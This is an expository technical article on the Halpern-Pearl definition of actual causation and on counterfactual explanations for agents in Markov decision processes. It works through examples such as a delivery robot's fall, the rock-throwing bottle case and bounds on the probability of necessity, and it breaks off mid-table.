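# Actual causes and counterfactual explanations of what stochastic agents do

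## The question: which of the agent's actions brought this outcome about?

Actual causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about, as when a dropped match starts a forest fire. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential formal definition of it in 2001. Researchers have since tried to apply that definition to agents that act step by step in environments involving chance, such as delivery robots, autopilots and treatment policies learned from hospital data. When such an agent does badly, it is hard to determine which of its actions was the cause, because what follows each action depends partly on chance and a good choice can lead to a bad result.

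*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, a Safe and Trusted AI project description from King's College London, sets out the aim of finding the smallest set of units in one run of a sequential process such that changing them in a counterfactual model leads to a different outcome. The units can be observed steps, actions of the policy, or whole agents. Most of these terms need defining, and "counterfactual" needs the most care.

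### The agent, its choices and its luck

The usual model of an agent acting under chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP M = (S, A, P) has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ given state s and action a. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses an electric taxi as its example. The taxi drives on a three-by-three grid, and a state records its position, its battery charge from 0 to 5, and the status of its passenger. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the taxi gets stuck in traffic. The battery drains either way, and the taxi stops permanently when the charge reaches 0.

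A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks an action a = π(s) in each state s. Papers on formal verification, which checks mathematical models of systems against stated requirements, call it a scheduler. A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is the sequence of states and actions that occurred in one run. The outcome is the event on that trajectory that we want to explain, such as an empty battery. Fixing the policy removes the choice of actions and turns the MDP into a Markov chain M^π, which has only states and transition probabilities. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) defines the probability of moving from s to s′ in this chain as the probability that the MDP assigns to s′ when the agent takes action π(s) in s.

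The smallest interesting case has a single decision. A delivery robot comes to a fork, where it can take the ramp and fall with probability 0.3, or take the corridor and fall with probability 0.1. If it doesn't fall, it arrives. The robot's policy is π(fork) = ramp, and on this run it fell, so the trajectory is τ = (fork, ramp, fallen). The Markov chain for this robot has two arrows out of the fork, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and doesn't include the corridor, so we have to go back to the MDP to ask about the corridor.

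### Noise, contexts and interventions

Halpern and Pearl use a different kind of model, the structural causal model C = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. It links a set of variables V by equations F, each of which gives one variable's value from its direct causes and from hidden noise U, which has a probability distribution P(U). *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example X = U + Y. If Y is 3 and U is 2, then X is 5, whatever values the other variables take. Y helps determine X, but rearranging the equation to solve for Y does not make X a cause of Y.

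A context u is one full setting of the noise, and in models without causal loops it determines everything that happens. Which variables count as noise depends on the modeller. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, mention a physician who prescribes without access to the patient's DNA. The DNA is part of the noise for that physician, but not for a colleague who has the test results.

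An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged, so only X and the variables downstream of it can change. If an engineer forces the robot into the corridor, whatever had inclined it towards the ramp stays the same. People sometimes reason upstream instead ("had it taken the corridor, it must have had different orders"), and *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) generalises the definition of cause partly to allow such reasoning. Most work on MDPs uses only interventions.

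*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) writes an MDP as a structural causal model with the equations Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ) and Aₜ = π(Sₜ). All the randomness is in the noise Uₜ, so once Uₜ is fixed, the current state and action determine the next state. For the robot, Fall = f(Route, U), where U might include a wet patch, a badly stowed parcel and anything else outside the model. Values of U with a total probability of 0.3 lead to a fall on the ramp, and values with a total probability of 0.1 lead to a fall in the corridor. The MDP does not determine how much these two sets of values overlap.

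### Three questions about one fall

With this vocabulary one can put three different questions about the robot:

1. Of the logged runs in which the robot took the ramp, what share ended in a fall? This is a question of observation, written P(fall | ramp).
2. If an operator sends a robot down the corridor, how likely is it to fall? This is a question of intervention, and the answer is an interventional probability, P(fall | do(corridor)).
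3. This robot took the ramp and fell. How likely is it that it would have fallen on this same run, had it taken the corridor? This is a counterfactual probability, P(fall_corridor | ramp, fall), where the subscript marks the action imagined in place of the real one.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl arranged such questions in a three-level hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. A model that can answer questions at one level can answer those below it, but *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states that a question at a higher level does not in general reduce to a lower one.

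Conclusions drawn at different levels can differ sharply, as they do in a clinic example that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) works through. The noise U is a patient's age on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The physician gives treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everybody else. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if U is below 0.4. Under treatment 1, a patient recovers only if U is below 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4. If η is 0.1, the clinic's records will show that 37.5 per cent of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does, since those patients are all too old. Treatment 1 looks better in these records, but 40 per cent of patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, and only 30 per cent would if it gave everyone treatment 1.

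The same equations also yield counterfactuals. If a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover, their U lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Treatment 0 would have worked only if U lies below 0.4, so the counterfactual probability of recovery is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. Neither of the earlier figures for treatment 0 (nobody in the records, 40 per cent under intervention) is right for this patient. The calculation follows the general recipe that Lally and colleagues describe, which is to work out which values of the noise fit what happened and how probable each now is, then impose the other action and compute the result with the updated noise.

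An MDP's transition table can belong to either of the two lower levels. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a toy shop whose manager makes stocking errors that affect both the day's order and the next day's stock. In the manager's logs, an empty shop that ordered nothing was full the next day with probability 0.1. If somebody else imposes the decision to order nothing, the probability is 0.82. Either number would look plausible in a transition table, so it is easy to overlook which level the table belongs to. For the robot, 0.3 and 0.1 are interventional probabilities. Nothing hidden influences both its choice of route and its chance of falling, so about 30 per cent of the runs in a long log of ramp runs will end in a fall. The 0.1 has to come from other robots or from tests, since a robot that always takes the ramp produces no data about the corridor. None of these numbers is the counterfactual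 probability.

### General causes and single cases

Philosophers have long distinguished general causes (type causality) from causes in a single case (token or actual causality). Halpern illustrates the first with "smoking causes lung cancer" and the second with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. A single-case claim can also pick out one of several factors that were present, as when an investigator concludes that the faulty brakes caused the accident and that the rain and the driver's drunkenness did not. The two fall probabilities establish the general claim that ramps are more dangerous than corridors for this robot. The traditional way to approach the single-case claim that taking the ramp caused this fall is to apply the lawyer's but-for test by asking whether the fall would have happened if the robot had not chosen the ramp. That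 test leads to the third of the three questions.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026), in *From Type to Token*, stress that an interventional probability is an average over the noise and so describes a population, while an individual corresponds to one setting u of the noise. They grant that a structural causal model can express an action's effect on an individual, by solving the equations twice with the same u, once for each action, and comparing the results. They object that the standard theorems and estimates concern averages, so the individual enters only as something to average over. They accept that knowledge of a single cause depends on contrasts between populations, but they hold that the population supplies only evidence for the single-case fact and is not part of that fact.

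Their remedy is to translate causal models into Petri nets, a graphical formalism for processes that run side by side. One can accept their diagnosis without adopting this remedy. Nobody observes u. The robot's log contains only a route and a fall, so whatever tipped the robot over on that run has to be inferred.

Verification researchers draw nearly the same distinction in terms of time. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) call an analysis backward if the analyst looks for the causes of an effect that has already happened, and forward if the analyst asks what could cause what across all possible runs. Engineers need forward analysis when they design a system and backward analysis when they examine a failure. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) matches forward causality with general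 causes and backward causality with causes in a single case. Baier and colleagues add that probabilistic accounts tend to be forward, because a probability refers to a whole collection of runs. The question about the robot's fall is therefore backward, while the probabilities in the model used to answer it are forward.

### Two kinds of "why"

"Why did the robot fall?" is also easy to confuse with "Why did the robot choose the ramp?", which is about how the agent reached its decision. Its designers may have rewarded quick deliveries so heavily that the extra risk was worth taking. That would explain the choice on every run, including the seven in ten that end well, but it wouldn't establish whether the choice caused the fall.

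*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) addresses why an agent chose an action. In its example, a self-driving car has stopped behind a truck, and a passenger wonders whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass, or broken. The paper uses a structural causal model of the computation that produces the policy. The model's variables are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the estimated value of each state, and the event to be explained is that the policy picks action a in state s. The method applies Halpern and Pearl's framework to find causes within the planning process. Because such explanations can also refer to events that have not happened yet, *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025), which explains an agent's moves within a single run of a Mario game, adds "anticipatory" explanations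 to the retrospective ones.

Most research on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, known as explainable reinforcement learning, concerns the agent's behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular choice of action. The phrase "counterfactual explanation" is ambiguous in this literature. Saulières uses it for a change to the input, such as the state, that would have made the agent act differently. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a change to the agent's actions that would have given a better outcome, and only this second meaning is relevant to why the robot fell.

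### Why sequences are hard, and who studies them

Explaining a single prediction is simpler, at least in principle. A loan classifier that computes a fixed function gives the same output for the same input, so an analyst can test whether the applicant's salary made the difference by changing it and running the classifier again. This does not work for the robot, because a second trip, this time down the corridor, would be subject to fresh noise. Even a thousand such trips would only confirm the interventional probability of 0.1.

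The question is harder to answer for longer runs because, as the Safe and Trusted AI project stresses, the steps depend on one another. Suppose the taxi's battery runs out after a detour and two traffic jams. Had the taxi skipped the detour, it would have been on other squares at later times, where its policy might have chosen other moves, and it is unclear whether the same jams would have held it up. The analyst has to decide what to hold fixed. A run of twenty actions also has more than a million subsets of actions, any of which might be the smallest set that mattered. The number of states grows with the size of the grid. Schmidt and colleagues count 93 states for the taxi on its small grid and about ten million on a 100-by-100 grid.

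Researchers in formal verification came to the problem from debugging. A model checker, a program that tests whether a model of a system meets its specification, can return a run that violates the specification. Baier and colleagues observe that such a run shows an engineer that the system fails but gives little understanding of why. In 2021 they knew of only a few studies of probabilistic causes in models like MDPs. More have followed. Rafieioskouei and colleagues, for example, search for the causes of safety violations in a simulated F-16 autopilot. Reinforcement learning researchers often want to repair a policy. Lally and colleagues, for example, look for the fewest changes of action that would have given a suboptimal policy a better result. Philosophers, chiefly David Lewis in 1973, gave the but-for idea its modern form, and they also supplied many of the difficult cases that any definition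 has to handle. Halpern and Pearl designed their definition to handle those cases in models where the context determines everything that happens.

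## The Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause

The but-for test, an idea David Hume stated in 1748, counts event A as a cause of event B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. It usually gives the answer people expect. If the robot slipped on a wet patch on the ramp, and nothing in the corridor would have made it fall, choosing the ramp was a but-for cause of the fall.

The but-for test fails when something else would have brought about the same outcome. In a story that Halpern takes from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test, yet most people would say that she broke the bottle and Billy didn't. Philosophers call this pattern preemption.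 The 2005 journal version of *Causes and Explanations* gives a legal example, in which two fires advance on a house. If fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, many juries would call fire A the actual cause, even though fire B would certainly have destroyed the house.

### The bottle in equations

Halpern and Pass write the story as a structural causal model with five variables, each of which is 1 if its event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The noise U can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The first digit determines whether Suzy throws, and the second determines whether Billy does.

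- ST (Suzy throws) is 1 if the first digit of U is 1.
- BT (Billy throws) is 1 if the second digit of U is 1.
- SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) equals ST.
- BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle) is 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0.
- BS (the bottle shatters) is 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1.

In the context U = 11, both children throw. Solving the equations from the top gives ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If someone stops Suzy from throwing, this sets ST to 0. SH then becomes 0, so BH becomes 1, and BS is still 1.

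Lewis's 1973 theory allowed one event to cause another through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. That doesn't help here. Suzy's hit depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her hit, because Billy's rock would have struck the intact bottle if hers had missed.

### The three conditions

Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, the simplest of the three, has three conditions. Let M be a causal model, u a context, φ the outcome, and X = x the candidate cause, which may be one event or several events together. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if:

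1. AC1: X = x and φ both happen in (M, u).
2. AC2: there is a set W of other variables, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w is the value that W actually has in u. In words, the outcome does not happen in context u if an intervention changes X to x′ and holds W at its actual value.
3. AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

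AC1 excludes events that never happened. AC3 removes irrelevant detail; without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2, the difficult condition, is the but-for test, except that the analyst may hold other variables at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. These fixed values are the contingency, and a triple (W, w, x′) that passes the test is a witness. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test.

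Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle shattering, with the witness ({BH}, 0, 0). AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle shattered. For AC2, W contains only BH, which is held at its actual value, 0. Setting ST to 0 then makes SH = 0, and the bottle stays whole. AC3 holds automatically because the cause is a single event.

Billy's throw also satisfies AC1, but it fails AC2. The set W of frozen variables can be any of the eight subsets of {ST, SH, BH}, including the empty set, and the actual values of these variables are 1, 1 and 0. Whichever of them we freeze, SH remains 1 when Billy doesn't throw, so the bottle still shatters. The approach that worked for Suzy's throw would require freezing SH at 0, but its actual value is 1. Billy's throw isn't part of a larger cause either. Changing both throws does keep the bottle from shattering, but Suzy's throw satisfies AC1 and AC2 on its own,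 so AC3 rules out the pair.

Halpern and Pass concede that freezing variables seems ad hoc at first, but they defend it on the grounds that it isolates one causal path from the others. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. One can test whether gender made a difference through salary alone by changing gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value. Freezing BH likewise leaves only the path from Suzy's throw through her own rock. On this reading, an actual cause is a but-for cause conditional on some fact about the actual situation. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* that an equivalent definition can be given with Lewis-style conditionals, which don't require interventions.

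### What the earlier versions allowed

The original definition, in Halpern and Pearl's 2001 conference paper, also called *Causes and Explanations*, was more permissive about contingencies because it let the analyst set the variables in W to values they never took. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, the analyst could imagine that Billy hadn't thrown, in which case the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws. But the analyst could equally imagine that Suzy hadn't thrown, and Billy's throw would then also count as a cause.

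Halpern and Pearl blocked this with a second requirement. The outcome must still happen when X keeps its actual value and W takes its imagined values, even if the analyst resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and the analyst resets BH to its actual value of 0.

In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 version of the definition. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C fires a gun that he loaded himself. In symbols, D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact A loaded B's gun, B didn't shoot, and C did. Nobody would say that A's loading the gun caused the death. But the 2001 version lets us suppose that B shot and C didn't. The death then depends on whether A loaded the gun, so A's loading it counts as a cause.

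The 2005 version therefore required that the outcome still occur when only part of the imagined contingency holds. If C doesn't shoot but B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so A no longer counts as a cause.

Other counterexamples followed, including one that Halpern credits to Jonathan Livengood. Candidate A wins an election against B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the two people who voted for B did not cause A's victory, but they count as causes if a third candidate, C, is on the ballot and gets no votes. In the contingency where eight of A's supporters switch to C, the count is 9–2–8. If one of B's voters also switched to C, A and C would tie, so A's win in that contingency depends on that person voting for B.

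Halpern's 2015 revision removes the source of these problems by allowing variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. The reason is that when people argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, they point to what actually happened: her rock hit and his did not. The extra requirement about resetting variables is then unnecessary because it follows from the other conditions. A's loading of the gun and the votes for B no longer count as causes.

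Any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions. The versions differ when two events are each sufficient for the outcome. Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each is a cause. Under the 2015 version, neither is a cause alone, because the forest still burns if one is removed and the other is held at its actual value. The cause is the pair, and each event is part of it. Halpern argues that people often use "cause" for what this version calls part of a cause. The 2015 version is the strictest, since anything that is part of a cause under it is a full cause under the other two.

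### How hard it is to decide

Each revision also changed how much computation it takes to decide whether something is a cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) worked this out for the 2005 version in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, which also reports earlier results for the 2001 version. Halpern worked it out for the 2015 version.

| Version | Values the analyst may give W | Deciding whether any candidate is a cause | Deciding whether a single event is a cause |
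|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any, if the outcome survives resetting | Same as for a single event | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has two values |
| 2005 | Any, under a stricter test of survival | D₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | Actual values only | D₁ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |

A problem is in the class NP if a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding it may take an exhaustive search. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Under the 2015 version, a witness is such a proof, because checking it only requires solving the equations once. Under the 2005 version, checking a witness means testing the outcome against every subset of the contingency and every subset of the remaining variables, which puts the problem one level higher, in Σ₂ᴾ. The D classes arise because a candidate made of several events must also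 satisfy AC3, so one must show both that it has a witness and that no smaller candidate does. AC3 never matters under the 2001 version, because every cause is a single event. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that a cause can contain several events under the 2005 version, contrary to what the journal paper had claimed.

Halpern's proof for single events shows why the search is hard even under the 2015 version. The proof takes any logical formula over variables X₁ to Xₙ and builds a model in which they all copy another variable, X₀, which is 0. Changing X₀ to 1 turns every copy to 1, except those the analyst freezes at 0. Choosing which copies to freeze therefore sets each variable's truth value. Finding a witness means finding values that make the formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

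Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, review the software for finding actual causes. The exact methods use a constraint solver to apply the definition, but they work only if every variable has two values and the analyst knows all the equations. The paper proposes an approximate algorithm that tries interventions, keeps the ones that come closest to removing the outcome, and builds on those. It needs a way to test whether an intervention removes the outcome, such as a simulator, and a problem-specific score for how close an intervention comes. For stochastic models, the paper adds a procedure that spends more samples on the interventions whose effects are still uncertain. Such a program can run on a simulated robot, but this leaves open what it means for an intervention to remove an outcome that depends on chance.

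### Verdicts depend on the choice of variables

The bottle example works only because the model includes SH and BH. A coarser model could have only ST, BT and BS, with the bottle shattering if either child throws. Suzy and Billy then play identical roles, and no definition based only on the equations could distinguish them. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) conclude in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that, in general, showing that one event preempted another requires a variable whose value differs according to which of them was the real cause. Lawyers use the same kind of evidence when they show that the fatal bullet entered from the left, where A was standing, and not from the right.

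More detail doesn't always settle the matter, however. Halpern gives three models of the forest fire in which the lightning and the match have the same overall effect on the fire:

- With variables for the lightning, the match and the fire only, the lightning and the match are a cause together, and neither is one alone.
- If the model also records whether the fire came from the lightning only, the match only or both, each of the two is a cause by itself.
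- If the model adds just one variable, for whether the match alone started the fire, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one.

Halpern considers this reasonable because a modeller who adds variables for the mechanism cares about the mechanism. It is harder to accept for someone investigating an accident. A similar example about a train applies directly to the delivery robot. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If the model has one variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. But it becomes a cause if the model has separate variables for "took the left track" and "took the right track", because one can freeze "took the left track" at 0 and flip the switch back, and then the train takes neither track and doesn't arrive.

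Now suppose the robot was in a state where it would have fallen on either route. If the model contains only Route and Fall, choosing the ramp did not cause the fall. If the model has separate variables for "fell on the ramp" and "fell in the corridor", we can freeze the second at 0 and send the robot down the corridor, and it doesn't fall. Choosing the ramp then counts as a cause of the fall, even though avoiding the ramp would not have prevented it.

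Halpern and Pearl call this dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think people who disagree about a cause should debate which model better represents the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock add that only the choice of variables is subjective. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and an experimenter can in principle check them by intervening. One of their rules for choosing variables is that they should not be logically related, as "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" are. By this rule the train's two track variables are suspect, because a train cannot be on both tracks at once. The same objection applies to the robot's two kinds of fall.

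Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that under the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, an event can alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one as variables are added to the model, even if the relations among the existing variables stay the same. Each reversal in the proof relies on a new variable taking an abnormal value. If the definition excludes abnormal contingencies, then under suitable assumptions an event that has stopped being a cause cannot become one again.

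### Needless precautions and what is normal

Some verdicts seem wrong even when nobody disputes the model. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the person who drinks it survives. Few people would say that the antidote caused the survival. But the equations have the same form as those for the forest fire, because the drinker survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. The antidote is therefore a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, and part of a cause, together with the absence of poison, under the 2015 version. Any definition that uses only the equations must treat the two stories alike. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) calls this the problem of isomorphism.

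They solve this by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are, where a world assigns a value to every variable except the noise. A witness then counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. Survival depends on the antidote only in a world where somebody poisoned the coffee. If that world is less normal than the actual one, the witness doesn't count and the antidote is not a cause.

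The approach also handles omissions, too many of which count as causes under the but-for test. In another of their examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient called Billy forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated Billy, so each of their omissions is also a but-for cause of his staying ill. Halpern and Hitchcock give the actual world rank 2, where a higher rank means less normal. The world where the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1, and a world where some other doctor steps in has rank 3, so only the assigned doctor's omission still counts as a cause.

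Experimental evidence supports the idea that people reason this way. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a university department let administrative assistants take pens from the office but forbade professors from taking them. Subjects were more likely to call the professor's taking a pen a cause than the assistant's, though the situation was otherwise similar.

Halpern and Hitchcock themselves raise the worry that a modeller can now make almost any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. In their own antidote example, the verdict depends on fine details of the ranking. Their 2011 paper gives rank 1 to a world with either poison or antidote in the coffee, and rank 2 to a world with both. The actual world, with antidote only, therefore ties with the witness, with poison only, so the witness is admissible and the antidote counts as a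 cause. To get the intended result, that the antidote is not a cause, one must rank poisoning as less normal than giving an antidote, or treat the two worlds as incomparable, as Halpern does in 2015.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that norms are not arbitrary, because they come from statistics, morality, the rules of institutions and the proper functioning of parts, and people can argue about them in court. But these sources can conflict. If "normal" means frequent, any world in which the delivery robot takes the corridor is less normal than what happened, because under its policy the robot always takes the ramp. No choice the robot makes under a fixed policy could then be a cause. If "normal" means following a safety rule that requires robots to use corridors, taking the ramp can be a cause again.

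Adding a variable sometimes makes normality rankings unnecessary. If the model records whether the antidote neutralised any poison, the antidote stops being a cause, because it neutralised none. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer have used such cases to argue that the definition doesn't need normality at all. Halpern disagrees, because no theorem guarantees that a suitable variable always exists.

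### A known model and a known context

Halpern has said that no such definition can be convincingly proved right, only shown to be useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the cycle of proposals and counterexamples as ongoing. For a stochastic agent, though, the more basic difficulty is that Halpern and Pearl assumed in 2001 that the analyst knows the equations, the context and all the relevant events, and only has to pick out the causes. Every step of the bottle example used that knowledge. We knew that Billy's rock would have hit because the equations and U = 11 implied it.

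The equations are also deterministic. Lightning doesn't always start a fire, and an equation could make it do so with probability 0.8. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, decides against this because it "would lead to rather complicated definitions". He prefers to put everything that determines whether a fire starts into a hidden variable. An analyst who is unsure of the context can then assign probabilities to the possible contexts and models, and calculate the probability that one event caused another.

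The robot's log is consistent with a context in which the robot would have fallen only on the ramp and with one in which it would have fallen on either route. In a model with just Route and Fall, choosing the ramp is a cause of the fall in the first context, with an empty contingency, but not in the second. To calculate the probability that choosing the ramp was a cause, the analyst would need to know how likely each context is given the fall, which the MDP's two fall probabilities do not determine.

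## Why a Markov decision process does not fix its own counterfactuals

To write an MDP as a structural causal model, with Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ), an analyst has to choose a function f and a distribution for the noise Uₜ that together reproduce the MDP's transition probabilities. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez note in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) that this is always possible. For the delivery robot, one choice is to draw U uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the robot falls on the ramp if U is below 0.3 and in the corridor if U is below 0.1. Many other choices fit the same two probabilities but can imply different outcomes for what would have happened on a particular run.

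### From one run to a counterfactual MDP

The recipe that gave the clinic's patient a 0.2 chance of recovery has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. For the robot that took the ramp and fell, with the noise model just given, they go as follows:

1. Abduction: the robot fell on the ramp, so U was below 0.3, and every value between 0 and 0.3 is equally likely.
2. Action: the robot takes the corridor instead, with the same noise.
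3. Prediction: in the corridor the robot falls only if U is below 0.1, which now has probability 1/3, so it would have arrived with probability 2/3.

On a longer run, the analyst does this at every step. Each step has its own independent noise, so all the evidence about Uₜ comes from the one transition at time t, from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ under action aₜ. Had the agent been in state s at that time and taken action a, the counterfactual probability of reaching state s′ would be

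Qₜ(s′ | s, a) = P( f(s, a, Uₜ) = s′ | Sₜ = sₜ, Aₜ = aₜ, Sₜ₊₁ = sₜ₊₁ ).

The counterfactual MDP for a run has the original states, actions and rewards. It starts where the run started, and at each time t it uses Qₜ in place of the original transition probabilities. If the agent repeats its real action in its real state, the real next state follows with probability 1, because the same noise gives the same result. Once the agent departs from the real run, the next state is usually still random, because the run only narrows down the possible values of the noise.

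In any one context all the noise is fixed, so taking the ramp either was or was not a but-for cause of the fall. An analyst who doesn't know the context can still calculate the posterior probability that it was. This is the total probability of the contexts that fit the run and in which changing the action removes the outcome, divided by the total probability of all the contexts that fit the run. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, call this the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that Y would have been false if X had been false, given that both were true. For the robot, X is "took the ramp" and Y is "fell". A model with only these two variables has nothing to hold fixed as a contingency, so PN is also the probability that taking the ramp was an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition.

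### What 0.3 and 0.1 leave open

For this question, contexts differ only in whether the robot would fall on each route, which makes four kinds of context. Let x be the total probability of the contexts in which it would fall on either route. The robot falls on the ramp with probability 0.3, so the contexts in which it would fall only on the ramp have probability 0.3 − x. Likewise, those in which it would fall only in the corridor have probability 0.1 − x. That leaves 0.6 + x for the contexts in which it wouldn't fall at all. No probability can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.1, and every value in that range fits the MDP exactly. Since the robot did fall on the ramp,

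PN = (0.3 − x) / 0.3.

This equals 2/3 when x is 0.1 and 1 when x is 0, and it takes every value in between.

Ordinary mechanisms can produce both ends of the range. Suppose that falls depend only on how loosely someone stowed the parcel, and that any parcel loose enough to topple the robot in the corridor would also topple it on the ramp. Then x is 0.1. Suppose instead that the robot falls whenever the floor is wet, and that a cleaner mops the ramp before 30 per cent of runs and the corridor before 10 per cent, but never both before the same run. Then x is 0. If the two floors get wet independently, x is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03.

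| Kind of context | Loose parcel | Independent wet floors | One cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on either route | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Falls only on the ramp | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Falls only in the corridor | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Falls on neither | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Probability of necessity | 2/3 | 0.9 | 1 |

Tian and Pearl derive the general result. Let p be the probability of the outcome under the action taken, and r its probability under the alternative. If nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, then

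max(0, p − r) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − r) / p.

They prove that these bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. When p is larger than r, the lower bound is 1 − r/p, which depends only on how many times likelier the action makes the outcome. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a party responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk, and the formula supports this practice, because PN is then above one half. The ramp triples the risk of falling, so it was more probably than not a but-for cause of this fall, whichever noise model is right. If the corridor's fall probability were only 0.01, PN would be at least 0.97.

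The bounds are much less helpful when the agent took the safer action. If the robot had taken the corridor and fallen, p would be 0.1 and r would be 0.3, and PN could be anything from 0 to 1. PN is 0 with the loose parcel, because the ramp would certainly not have saved the robot, and 1 with the cleaner, because it certainly would have. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reaches both extremes in the same way with a two-variable example, whose noise variable has one value for each of the four kinds of context. Beckers cites a general proof by Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim that such a variable covers every possible underlying model.

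More runs would not narrow the range, even in a randomised trial, because no run takes both routes. A more detailed log might narrow it. If the robot recorded whether each floor was wet, part of the noise would become part of the state, and an engineer could see whether the corridor was dry when the robot fell on the ramp. But the larger MDP would leave the remaining noise undetermined in the same way.

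The same gap affects the electric taxi, which gets stuck in traffic on one move in ten. Suppose it got stuck on its third move after a detour. Three models can all assign every move a success probability of 0.9, yet assign different probabilities to the taxi having got stuck at that moment in another part of town. If each jam affects the whole town, the probability is 1. If jams in different streets are independent, it is still 0.1, and if only one street can be jammed at a time, it is 0.

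### When the order of the states matters

With more than two possible next states, even the order in which a simulator lists them can change the answer. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four next states and two actions:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
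| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

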